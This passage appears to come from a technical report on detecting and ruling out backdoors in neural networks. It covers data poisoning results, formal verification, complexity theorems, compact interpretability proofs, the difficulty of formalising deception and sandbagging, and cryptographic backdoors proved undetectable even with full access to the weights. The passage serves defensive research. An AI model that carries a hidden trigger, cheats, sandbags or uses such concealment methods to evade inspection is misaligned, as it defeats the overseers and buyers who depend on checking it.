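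The effect also appeared with a more worrying trait. The researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on minor tasks, each with an instruction to cheat. Under that instruction, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, about the same rate as before the fine-tuning. When four fifths of the examples were clean, the rate under that instruction rose to 15.7%, but the rate under an ordinary instruction did not change. Diluting the data with clean examples is not always necessary, since a second, smaller model learned to answer in German from poisoned lists alone once it had 100,000 of them.

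An inspector cannot rule out this kind of backdoor by reading training examples one at a time, or by training a test model on the suspicious examples alone. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the same examples were nearly harmless in one dataset and planted a backdoor in another, so a certificate about the data would have to cover the combined effect of the whole dataset. At present, the only way to determine that effect is to train a model on the whole dataset and examine the resulting weights.

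## Proving that a network has no hidden trigger

Once training ends, the weights define a fixed mathematical function. Anyone who can read the weights could therefore try to prove that the function has no trigger, regardless of what data it learned from or who handled the file. Formal verification researchers have built programs that prove statements about neural networks, and these work well for small networks and narrow questions. The absence of a trigger is harder to prove than the statements these programs usually handle, and for a language model there is no agreed way to state it formally.

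### How a verifier reaches a proof

A verifier receives a network, a set of permitted inputs and a property that the output should have. It tries either to prove that the property holds for every permitted input or to find a counterexample. The set is usually infinite, or too large to test every input individually.

Proofs are possible because the function inside each neuron, $\max(0,z)$, is so simple. Engineers call it a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It has two cases, and each is linear:

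$$h = \max(0,z) \iff (z \le 0 \text{ and } h = 0) \;\text{ or }\; (z \ge 0 \text{ and } h = z).$$

If the verifier assumes one of the two cases for every neuron, the whole network becomes a list of linear equations and inequalities. Standard software can quickly determine whether any permitted input satisfies the list and also breaks the property. But there can be as many as $2^n$ combinations of cases for $n$ neurons, which is about a quadrillion for 50 neurons.

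Verifiers avoid checking most of these combinations by working with bounds. Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two neurons $h_1 = \max(0,x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0,-x)$, and the output $y = h_1 + h_2$. Suppose we want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the claim because it ignores that the two neurons can't both be positive at once. The verifier can then split the problem into two cases. If $x \ge 0$, the second neuron is 0 and $y = x \le 1$. If $x \le 0$, the first neuron is 0 and $y = -x \le 1$. The claim holds in both cases, which completes the proof. Verification researchers call this method branch and bound. It reduces the number of cases to check because the verifier splits only where its bounds are too loose.

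Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits needed. For $z$ between −1 and 1, $\max(0,z)$ is at most $(1+z)/2$. So $h_1 \le (1+x)/2$ and $h_2 \le (1-x)/2$, and adding these bounds cancels the $x$ and gives $y \le 1$ without any splits. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in July 2026, passes linear bounds like these through the network layer by layer, adjusts them to be as tight as possible, and splits neurons if the bounds still don't prove the property. If the property were $y \le 0.9$, the search would end at the counterexample $x = 1$, which anyone can check by running the network once.

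A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every property that is true. Fast methods that only propagate bounds are usually sound but not complete, because a loose bound can leave a true property unproved.

The property that researchers verify most often is local robustness. If a network labels a picture $x^*$ as a cat, small changes to that picture should not alter the label:

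$$\text{for all } x \text{ with } \lVert x - x^* \rVert \le \varepsilon: \quad f_{\text{cat}}(x) \ge f_j(x) \text{ for every other label } j,$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the network's score for label $j$. The proof covers infinitely many pictures, but all of them lie close to one photograph.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the networks on which the leading tools competed. One standard test, a collision-detection network with five inputs, has 13,000 weights. The largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million, and its tests range from changes to a single pixel to small changes across the whole picture. Its size somewhat overstates the field's progress, because difficulty also depends on the architecture and the size of the region being checked. Transformers, the type of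 network behind language models, are particularly hard to verify. The α,β-CROWN team deliberately limited the competition's two image transformers to two or three layers, and these models classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. The tools must prove that the label stays the same when each colour value changes by at most 1/255.

The proof also assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, but the computer running it rounds them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that an attacker can exploit this difference. They built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but change their behaviour under a particular precision or order of operations. Every verifier they tested certified bounds that the running network then violated. A search over inputs would not find this kind of trigger, because it lies in the computer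 and not in the input. Doing the proof at higher precision doesn't help unless the deployed model also runs at that precision. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which limits rounding error, as one way to make practical guarantees possible. Otherwise a certificate has to specify the hardware and software as well as the weights.

### Why a trigger is harder to rule out than a fragile input

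Write $x[t]$ for the input $x$ with the pattern $t$ placed over part of it. A network $N$ has a backdoor with trigger $t$ if every input that carries $t$ receives the label the attacker wants:

$$\exists t\;\forall x:\; N(x[t]) = \text{target}.$$

The symbol $\exists$ means "there is" and $\forall$ means "for every". The absence of a backdoor is the opposite statement:

$$\forall t\;\exists x:\; N(x[t]) \ne \text{target}.$$

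For every possible pattern there must be at least one input on which it fails.

Local robustness neither implies the absence of a hidden trigger nor follows from it. A small white square in the corner of a photograph changes a few pixels by a large amount, so it can lie outside the region that a robustness proof covers. Conversely, small changes may fool a network on every photograph in a collection, but if each photograph needs a different change, there may be no single pattern that works on all of them.

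Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, worked out how much harder the trigger question is. If a network is not robust, a counterexample shows it, and checking the counterexample takes one run of the network. If the network is robust, there may be no short evidence of that. Computer scientists put questions of this kind in a class called co-NP. Deciding robustness and related properties is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can answer all such questions in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size.

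Wurm found that several properties a bank might care about belong to the same class. One is monotonicity, for example that a risk score never falls when a risk factor rises. Another is that the output does not depend on a private part of the input. A program that can verify robustness can also check monotonicity after some preparation of the problem.

Detecting a trigger is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy than checking a proposed one. Running the network on a few inputs can't confirm that a pattern is a trigger, because the pattern has to work on every input, and proving that it does is itself a co-NP problem. Wurm proved that trigger detection is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, provided that each part of the trigger takes one of finitely many values, as pixels in a digital image do.

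The proof treats the search for a trigger as a two-player game. The first player sets some switches, then the second player sets the rest and tries to satisfy a list of rules. The first player's switches represent the trigger, and the second player's represent the rest of the input. Wurm constructs a network that counts how many rules are satisfied and gives the attacker's label unless all of them are. A trigger therefore exists exactly when the first player has a setting that prevents the second from satisfying every rule, and deciding who wins such games is already known to be $\Sigma_2^P$-complete.

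It follows that nobody can build a complete trigger detector by calling a robustness verifier a number of times bounded by a fixed power of the network's size. Such a detector would imply that a hierarchy of complexity classes collapses, which most researchers consider very unlikely. One can still test every pattern separately, but a three-by-three square of grey pixels with 256 shades has $256^9$ possible patterns, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, at each position in the image.

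The condition about finitely many values matters in practice because many detection tools search for a trigger by adjusting its values smoothly, as if a pixel could take any real value. In Wurm's construction, a switch set to exactly one half counts as neither on nor off, so it satisfies no rule. If the only rule is "the switch is on or the switch is off", every on-or-off setting satisfies it, so the network has no trigger. But a smooth search can settle on one half and report a trigger that no attacker could use. Wurm suggests this as a possible reason why such tools sometimes reconstruct "triggers" that nobody planted. It remains open whether the smooth version of the problem is equally hard.

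The results above assume fixed weights. An operator might also ask whether a small change to the weights, from a memory fault or from an edit within a certificate's permitted limits, could make the network unsafe. If the weights can vary, the product $wx$ has two unknowns instead of one, so the constraints become polynomial rather than linear. Wurm proved that the question is then as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, the problem that defines the class $\exists\mathbb{R}$. This holds even for networks without ReLU, for which the usual verification questions are easy, and even when each weight can change only slightly. The proof relies on some weights being used in two places, as happens in many image networks. The difficulty for a single faulty weight is unknown. Computer scientists believe that $\exists\mathbb{R}$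 is harder than NP, the class of questions where a "yes" has short evidence, but they don't know how it compares with $\Sigma_2^P$.

These results concern the worst case. A given network may be much easier to check than the hardest one of its size, and the theorems don't establish that the networks attackers produce are hard to check. Cryptographers address this by constructing specific backdoors that resist detection, most recently in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

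### Certifying small image classifiers

Four years before Wurm's theorem, Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, certified some small networks against one kind of trigger. Their method draws a few images at random and checks whether any single pattern makes the network misclassify all of them. This removes the "for every input" condition and leaves only one quantifier, "there is a pattern", which ordinary verification can handle.

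If no pattern fools all five pictures in a sample, then no pattern fools every picture in the world. A single sample is therefore enough to exclude a perfect trigger. Real backdoors sometimes miss, however, so Pham and Sun set out to exclude any trigger that succeeds on at least a fraction $\theta$ of pictures, and for that they need statistics. A trigger with success rate $\theta$ fools all $K$ pictures in a random sample with probability of about $\theta^K$ or more. For $\theta = 0.9$ and $K = 5$,

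$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

If such a trigger existed, at most 41% of the samples could be safe, so a long run of safe samples makes the trigger implausible. In the worked example, the procedure stopped after 95 samples for one target label and after 188 for the slowest label. The statistical test is quite cautious, because six safe samples in a row would already occur less than once in 200 attempts if each had a 41% chance of being safe.

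For each sample, the program tries every possible patch position. It lets the pixels of a three-by-three patch take any value, keeps the rest of the picture fixed, and passes bounds through the network much as in the small example above. If the highest possible score for the attacker's label is below the lowest possible score for some other label, no patch at that position can make the network give this picture the attacker's label, and the program moves on. Otherwise, it collects the linear constraints from all the pictures and uses a solver to look for one set of nine pixel values that satisfies them all. Because the bounds are approximate, the resulting patch may not work on the real network, so the program tests it there and, if it fails, searches for a better one.

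Pham and Sun tested 51 networks that recognise handwritten digits, all trained on clean data. Most had three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons. For each network and each of the ten digits, the program checked whether any patch could make the network classify a set of pictures, drawn from the first 100 in the test collection, as that digit. In 455 of the 510 cases, it proved that no patch could. The full procedure with success rates was much slower, so they ran it on only six networks. With $\theta = 0.9$ and five pictures per sample, it cleared three networks for all ten digits and a fourth for nine. Checking one of the cleared networks, which had five layers of 50 neurons and about 50,000 weights, took nearly six hours per digit on average.

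In one network, the program found patches that made the network classify pictures as a 2 or a 5 at least 80% of the time, although nobody had planted a backdoor. A proof that a network has no trigger rules out such accidental weak spots as well as deliberate backdoors.

The guarantee applies only to a patch of the stated size that looks the same and sits in the same place on every picture. Pham and Sun leave out triggers that adapt to the picture, because proving that none exist would include proving ordinary robustness as a special case and be harder still. The guarantee also holds only for pictures sampled the same way as those in the test collection. Verifiers have become considerably faster since 2022, but a language model is many orders of magnitude larger than a digit classifier, and its trigger need not be a fixed pattern in a fixed place.

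### Does Rice's theorem make the problem impossible?

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that no amount of computing power would be enough. The argument is based on Rice's theorem (1953), under which no program can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program's input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

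Suppose someone had a perfect checker that reads any program and reports whether it always behaves well. An adversary could write a program that runs a copy of the checker on the program's own code, then misbehaves if the checker reports "safe" and always behaves well if it reports "unsafe". The checker would be wrong about this program, so no perfect checker exists.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, raised two objections to an earlier argument of this type. First, Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every machine, but it does not prevent anyone from proving something about a particular machine. Second, the theorem covers only properties that depend purely on what a machine computes. It does not apply to a property that includes a limit on running time or memory, because two machines with identical answers can differ in whether they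 have it. But a property that the theorem doesn't cover can still be undecidable, as an example from Fox shows, so the second objection is weaker than it may seem.

For a file of weights, the point about particular machines is enough, because a buyer wants to know about one network, not all possible programs. Most networks also perform a fixed number of operations for each token, so they always finish. If the input has at most $L$ bits, there are at most $2^L$ inputs, and one could in principle run the network on each and inspect the results. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this and propose building AI systems that are certain to stop. A language model inside an agent may run in a loop with no fixed end, but limiting the number of steps makes the question decidable again, at least if the agent's surroundings are also finite.

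Decidable in principle can still mean hopeless in practice. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a prompt of only 20 tokens has

$$(10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}$$

possible prompts. A computer that had tested a trillion trillion of them every second since the Big Bang would have finished about $4 \times 10^{41}$. Real prompts run to thousands of tokens.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that one can decide the safety of a finite system this way, but argues that the approach provides no general method or lasting guarantee. If a system can rewrite itself without restriction, no algorithm can always predict whether a property that holds today will survive the next change. This limits what can be certified about systems that keep modifying themselves, but it matters less for published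 weights, because a certificate for them would already be tied to a cryptographic hash and become invalid if even one bit changed.

So for fixed weights, the obstacle is the computing resources a proof can require. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a recent proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues that checking even simple properties of one simplified kind of transformer can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Like Wurm's theorems, this result concerns the hardest cases. Someone who understood the structure of a particular trained network might find a much shorter proof.

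### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on a deliberately simple task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what procedure it follows. The team trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and name the largest. There are $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so it was just feasible to try them all and compare the results with those of shorter proofs.

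In a transformer, a mechanism called attention determines how much each input token influences the output. In these models, the attention a number receives grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one. The model then copies the number that received the most attention, which is nearly always the largest, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

Knowing this, the researchers could leave out most of the cases. They proved that if one of these transformers answers correctly on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers in each, it also answers correctly on the inputs that mix those numbers. The work then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size and not with its fifth power. They shortened the proof further by treating the attention pattern as exactly the simple rule described above and allowing for the worst possible effect of everything the rule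 leaves out. The resulting theorems guarantee a minimum accuracy over all inputs:

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation of the network | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | about 2 million | 34.9% |

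The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. For even shorter proofs, the loss grows steeply.

The loss comes from the parts of the network that the explanation doesn't cover. They look like noise and have little effect in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. Suppose that a calculation has ten steps and each may be off by 10%. If the errors are random, they partly cancel and the result is typically off by about 30%. In the worst case they all push the result upwards, and it ends up at $1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$ times the correct value. Gross and colleagues had this problem in a single layer, where the attention rule is the product of several matrices. When they simplified the finished product, the error was small. When they simplified each matrix first and assumed the worst about the combination,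 the error bound became orders of magnitude larger than the true error and the guarantee was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up. This is a serious obstacle for large language models, which have dozens of layers or more. One suggestion is to replace worst-case allowances with estimates of typical behaviour, but then the result is no longer a proof, and an attacker has a reason to make the network atypical.

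Even with an accuracy guarantee, a model could contain a backdoor. If a trigger fixes two of the four numbers, it appears in only 4,096 of the 16.8 million inputs, or 0.024%. A model that failed on all of them could still be 99.97% accurate, which is better than the experiment's average for models without a backdoor. The theorem could average over only the inputs that contain a particular trigger, but someone would have to specify the trigger first. To exclude all triggers, the proof would have to bound accuracy on the worst group of inputs instead of average accuracy, which makes the unexplained remainder a bigger problem.

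Two follow-up papers from late 2024 extended the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* covered feed-forward layers, which the first study had left out and which hold a large share of the weights in most transformers. The network adds numbers as on a clock face, and its feed-forward layer approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing one slice of the area under a curve. This explanation allows a proof to bound what the layer does without running it on every input. The time this takes is roughly proportional to the number of weights, which is about as fast as a proof can be, since it has to read each weight at least once.

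*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used compact proofs to settle a disagreement between two research teams over how networks had learned to combine rearrangements of a few objects. It turned both teams' accounts, and a new one, into proofs of the networks' accuracy. The new account gave better guarantees from shorter proofs, which is evidence that it leaves less of the network unexplained. A plausible but wrong account will not produce a good guarantee. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, considered compact proofs promising for this reason after comparing four approaches to interpretability by standards from the philosophy of science.

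So far, the method has been more useful for testing explanations than for certifying models. Researchers look for backdoors in large models with tools that provide experimental evidence rather than proof.

### No accepted formula for deception

Even with unlimited computing power, a verifier needs a precise statement to prove. The one suggested earlier for the loan model, that changing the amount by less than a dollar never alters the decision, is too strict. If a model with no hidden trigger would approve a $10,000 loan for an applicant but refuse the same person $50,000, there must be two amounts in that range, one cent apart, that get different decisions. Every model whose decisions depend on the amount therefore violates the requirement. A workable version has to exempt borderline cases, perhaps by requiring only that a tiny change never turn a clear refusal into an approval, and someone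 must decide what counts as a clear refusal.

Wurm makes a similar point about privacy. The requirement that an output not depend at all on a secret part of the input is easy to write down, but almost every trained network will break it by some negligible amount. People want the output not to depend appreciably on the secret, and that version of the problem is a level harder.

The trigger formula does not work for a language model. The formula is true if some piece of text makes the model produce the attacker's output whatever else the prompt contains. The instruction "answer in French" nearly fits this description, as does any other instruction the model follows reliably. The formula would have to separate permitted influence from hidden influence, which depends on what the developer told users and what they would reasonably expect. It would also have to specify the bad output. For an image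 classifier, this means checking ten or a thousand labels. But a backdoored coding assistant might insert a security flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake, and whether a line of code is a flaw can depend on the rest of the program and on who runs it.

Deception adds further difficulties because, in ordinary usage, it means causing a false belief on purpose. A formula for it would need terms for what is true, what the reader will come to believe, what the model represents as true and what it is aiming at. The weights and the output contain none of these in a form that a verifier can use. Researchers try to read some of them from a model's internal values using classifiers trained on examples, but such a classifier is itself a neural network that can be wrong, and a proof about its output doesn't show that the output is correct.

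Großmann argues that the problem is general. Intentions cannot be observed directly, and if people decide what they intended only after something goes wrong, they can call almost any harm unintended. They must therefore set a testable requirement in advance. But people disagree about what they want from AI systems, their views change, and the right answer can depend on facts nobody knows yet. Großmann gives the example of a system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target, which is harmless until a new pathogen turns out to rely on nearly the same mechanism.

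The argument does not rule out proofs of narrow requirements, such as a list of actions that an agent may take. Those have clear formulas, though it is often easier to enforce them outside the model than to prove that the weights satisfy them. Melo and colleagues similarly propose a separate judging program that inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a safe default. The guarantee then holds whatever the weights contain, but it covers only the judge's definition of a good answer, and Melo and colleagues concede that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

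Sandbagging is no easier to define precisely than deception. If another prompt or a little further training makes a model perform much better than it did in a test, that doesn't prove the model was concealing an ability. Honest models also do better with a well-chosen prompt, and a little training can teach a new skill as well as reveal an old one.

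## Backdoors that cannot be detected even with full access to the weights

Wurm's theorems do not show whether the networks that attackers deliver are hard to check. Cryptographers study this question for particular attacks. They describe one way of altering a network, then try to prove that no detector can recognise the altered network, even by reading every weight. They have succeeded for several kinds of network, but not for language models trained in the usual way.

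### The distinguishing game

The claim takes the form of a game. A referee tosses a coin and, depending on the result, produces a model either by honest training or by the attacker's method. The detector receives the model with all its weights and has to say which it is. It knows how the attack works but not the attacker's secret, such as the trigger. If it is right with probability $p$, its advantage is

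$$\text{advantage} = |2p - 1|.$$

A detector's advantage is the share of backdoored models it flags minus the share of honest models it flags. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. A tool that flags 90% of backdoored models is therefore worthless if it also flags 90% of honest ones.

If a backdoor is computationally undetectable, every efficient algorithm's advantage in telling altered models from honest ones shrinks towards zero as the network grows, provided that some mathematical problem is as hard as people believe. If it is statistically undetectable, the advantage is small for every algorithm, however long it runs. It is at most the total variation distance between the distributions of honest and altered models, which is 0 if both methods produce every set of weights with the same probability and 1 if no set of weights could come from both.

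A real buyer may have evidence that the detector in the game lacks, such as an honest copy of the same model, which would let the buyer compare hashes. The game also requires an exact description of how honest weights are distributed. This is easy to give for weights that come straight from a random number generator, but nobody can yet give it for weights produced by training, which makes it hard to prove results about realistic networks.

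### The constructions of 2022

Goldwasser and colleagues gave the first proofs of this kind. Their black-box backdoor uses a digital signature scheme, which publishers also use to sign lists of files. The altered model adds a signature check to the ordinary classifier. The check treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. It fails on practically every input, and the model then returns the classifier's answer. If the signature is valid, the model returns whatever answer the key holder wants.

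To find even one input on which the altered and original models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. If the scheme is secure, no efficient algorithm can do that, even if the tester can also query the original model. A tester might find the 40-bit trigger described earlier through luck or a clever search, but a signature can be made long enough to defeat both. Even someone who has seen the backdoor used can't construct a new input that activates it. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that such a backdoor can also survive further training by gradient descent. However, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the signature-checking machinery is visible in the weights, so a white-box detector would easily find it.

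The white-box result therefore needs a different idea, and it covers a much narrower class of models. In random-feature learning, the hidden layer's weights are random and fixed, and training fits only the output stage. Suppose hidden neuron $i$ computes $\max(0, g_i \cdot x)$, where $g_i$ is its list of $d$ weights. In an honest network, all the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1. In the altered network, the variance of the weights along one secret direction $v$ is slightly higher, at $1+\theta$. Only a few of the $d$ entries of $v$ are nonzero.

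This small distortion is enough to carry a backdoor. For an input $x$, the average output of a hidden neuron works out as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sqrt{\lVert x\rVert^2 + \theta\,(v\cdot x)^2}.$$

An ordinary input $x$ is nearly orthogonal to the secret direction $v$, so $v \cdot x$ is close to zero and the network behaves like an honestly trained one. If the attacker adds $\lambda v$ to the input, the last term grows to about $\theta\lambda^2$. The hidden neurons then respond more strongly on average, which can push their total across the decision threshold.

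Anyone who knew $v$ could see the distortion at once by measuring the spread of the weights along $v$, but anyone else has to search for it. With $d = 10{,}000$ and 100 non-zero entries, there are about $10^{242}$ ways to choose their positions. Some methods are faster than trying them all and work if $\theta$ is large, but nobody knows an efficient one for small $\theta$. This detection problem is called sparse PCA, and the main evidence that it is hard is its link to another problem, planted clique. In planted clique, a coin toss decides whether any two people in a crowd of $n$ know each other, except that someone has hidden a group of $k$ who all know one another. If $k$ is well below $\sqrt{n}$, no known efficient algorithm can detect the group, and an efficient solution to sparse PCA would provide one.

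A second version replaces $\max(0,\cdot)$ with a cosine and relies on the hardness of lattice problems, which also underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. In both versions, the detector has access to the weights, the training data and the random numbers the trainer claims to have used.

A backdoor can be undetectable without giving the holder of its key any special power. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa report that outsiders can fool the cosine version of the backdoor more effectively without the key than its owner can with it, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

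The 2022 results also limit what verifiers can prove. Suppose a training method always produced networks that small input changes cannot fool, and someone found an undetectable backdoor for it. A sound verifier could never certify the backdoored networks, because small input changes do fool them. If it quickly certified most honest networks, it could tell the two kinds apart, and the backdoor would be detectable. So any efficient sound verifier would have to fail to certify nearly all the honest networks. This argument doesn't invalidate existing certificates for small networks, because it applies only to training methods for which such a backdoor exists.

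### A backdoor that unlimited computing power cannot reveal

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to networks with many layers and strengthened it from computational to statistical. Their theorem applies to networks that meet three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix $A$ of independent normal random numbers, which training leaves unchanged. It compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$, with $m$ much smaller than $n$.
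2. The remaining layers, taken together as a function $g$, neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. For some positive $a$ and $b$, $a\lVert u-w\rVert \le \lVert g(u)-g(w)\rVert \le b\lVert u-w\rVert$ for all $u$ and $w$. The ratio $b/a$ is the distortion.
3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Random compression roughly preserves the distances between data points, so engineers use it to make data smaller before further processing.

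The backdoor is a secret list $z$ of $n$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$, that the matrix almost cancels: $Az \approx 0$. For any input $x$,

$$g(A(x+z)) = g(Ax + Az) \approx g(Ax),$$

so $x$ and $x+z$ produce almost the same output. The same works for moderate multiples of $z$, which can change a picture visibly. Most backdoors make a small change to the input have a large effect, but this one makes a large change have almost none. In a face-matching system, for example, that could make two different pictures count as the same.

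The proof of undetectability rests on a surprising fact: honest matrices contain such lists too. There are $2^n$ possible lists, and a typical random matrix nearly cancels a great many of them. The dishonest trainer picks one in advance and draws a matrix to suit it. This makes a matrix more likely in proportion to the number of lists it nearly cancels. If that number were the same for every matrix, honest and altered matrices would have exactly the same distribution. In fact it varies a little, and Bogdanov and colleagues proved that the resulting total variation distance is of the order of

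$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}},$$

up to a logarithmic factor. The altered weights therefore contain almost nothing that honest weights lack. The difference is that the trainer knows one of the lists.

To measure what this knowledge is worth, the researchers define the strength of the backdoor. They take the smallest output gap that any efficient attacker without $z$ could achieve between two different inputs, and divide it by the largest gap between an input and its partner $x+z$. The strength is at least of the order of

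$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\cdot\text{distortion}}.$$

This part requires the assumption that lattice problems are hard, because an attacker with unlimited time could find a suitable list by trying every possible list.

For $n = 10{,}000$ and $m = 100$, ignoring the suppressed factors, the distance is $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$. The strength is $2^{100}/1{,}000$, or about $10^{27}$, before dividing by the distortion. Stronger compression improves both figures:

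| Outputs of the first layer ($m$), with $n = 10{,}000$ | Distance | Strength before dividing by distortion | How often a simple test guesses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.3 (no guarantee) | 54.5% |
| 500 | 0.22 | about 470 | 53.2% |
| 200 | 0.14 | about $8 \times 10^{11}$ | 52.0% |
| 100 | 0.10 | about $10^{27}$ | 51.4% |

A distance of 0.1 allows a detector to be right 55% of the time, which is not negligible by the usual cryptographic standard, where the detector's advantage must shrink faster than one over any fixed power of $n$. A better proof cannot remove the gap, because Bogdanov and colleagues found an efficient test that comes within a logarithmic factor of the limit. The test adds up the squares of all the entries in the first layer. For $m = 100$, the total for an honest matrix averages 1,000,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,414, while the total for an altered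 one averages about 100 less. The test reveals very little from a single model, as the last column of the table shows. But if a company delivered about 2,200 such models, either all honest or all altered with separate backdoors, the same test could distinguish the two cases with about 95% reliability.

The strength of $10^{27}$ also shrinks in practice. The permitted networks use a "leaky" version of ReLU that multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero. With the common slope of 0.01, each layer can multiply the distortion by up to 100. Thirteen layers could weaken the guarantee by a factor of $10^{26}$, and a fourteenth would eliminate it. The altered matrix also needs entries of roughly 100 bits each to cancel $z$ so precisely. Rounding them to ordinary 32-bit numbers would leave remainders of a few millionths, instead of less than $10^{-28}$.

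As a demonstration, the researchers trained a small network on pictures of clothing. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a separate simple classifier uses the embedding to identify the type of garment with about 89% accuracy. The classifier is separate because reducing the output to ten scores inside the network would require a second compressing layer, which the second constraint forbids. The theorem therefore excludes most ordinary classifiers. The demonstration network compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers. Putting these sizes into the formulas and ignoring constants gives a distance of 0.57 and a strength below 1, so the picture of a backdoored boot shows how the backdoor works but not that the guarantee holds.

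In separate experiments on single matrices, the planted list produced outputs of around $10^{-10}$, while the best results of three other search methods were between 0.03 and 0.13. That suggests a strength of about $10^9$, far more than the theorem guarantees for matrices of this size. Backdoors this strong are no longer statistically undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient algorithms may still be unable to detect them, but leave the question open.

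An honest developer could use the same construction to prove ownership. Only the person who trained the network can produce $z$, and anyone can check it by running the model on two inputs. As with the white-box constructions of 2022, the backdoored training differs from honest training only in its random numbers, so a buyer who supplies the first layer can rule out this backdoor.

### Image classifiers that people actually use

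Two papers from May 2026 tried to extend white-box undetectability to standard image classifiers, whose weights are trained rather than randomly generated.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) changed only the last layers of already trained classifiers. They added variation along secret sparse directions, which carries the backdoor, and random noise, which hides it. Since nobody knows the distribution of honestly trained weights, they compared the backdoored model with the same classifier with only the noise added. They proved that telling these two apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA. If sparse PCA is hard, the advantage of any efficient detector goes to zero as the layers get wider, but the theorem doesn't give a rate.

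Eggen and colleagues object that nobody would naturally produce the reference model. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that it doesn't matter, because the noise leaves the classifier's behaviour unchanged. A sound detector must therefore accept the reference model, and will then have to accept the backdoored model too. This argument is convincing if the detector is meant to flag only real backdoors. But a cautious buyer may be willing to reject harmless models as well. If honest publishers don't add noise and the buyer can recognise it, the buyer can refuse every noisy model, and the theorem does not apply to that policy.

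Choudhary and colleagues write that the reference model gives the same answer as the original on every input, but their lemma proves this only for inputs where the original scores one answer clearly above the others. In their experiments, the two models gave the same answer on between 97.17% and 99.97% of pictures, depending on the network and dataset.

The experiments covered three architectures and three datasets. With the trigger present, the altered models gave the attacker's answer 61% to 99.6% of the time on average. Three published detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12, although one reached 0.50 in two of the nine settings. In some cases, simply measuring accuracy would have worked better. On pictures of house numbers, the noisy reference version of the ResNet-18 network was 94.3% accurate and the backdoored version only 85.2%. Anyone who knew what accuracy to expect could have identified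 many of the altered models, so the theorem's limit for very wide layers evidently does not describe these networks at their actual size. The vision transformers came much closer to that limit. On a standard set of pictures of everyday objects, for instance, the backdoor lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial reference but do not prove that their backdoor is undetectable. A trained classifier already contains directions that separate one class from another, for example deer from horses. The researchers strengthen one of these directions in a layer near the output, so that a trigger pushes pictures of the first class into the second. Detecting the backdoor requires telling whether a pronounced direction was planted or learned. They conjecture that no practical test can do this for a buyer who has no clean model for comparison and cannot train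 one. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the result as extending a formal guarantee, but they acknowledge in their list of limitations that undetectability remains a conjecture.

The secret is also weaker here than in the proved constructions, because the direction is not random and a detector could estimate it from the model. The altered models gave the attacker's answer for 85% to 100% of triggered pictures, but the change to the weights explains only part of this success. For some pairs of classes, the same trigger already fooled the unaltered model most of the time, in one case for 96% of the pictures.

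### Obfuscated networks

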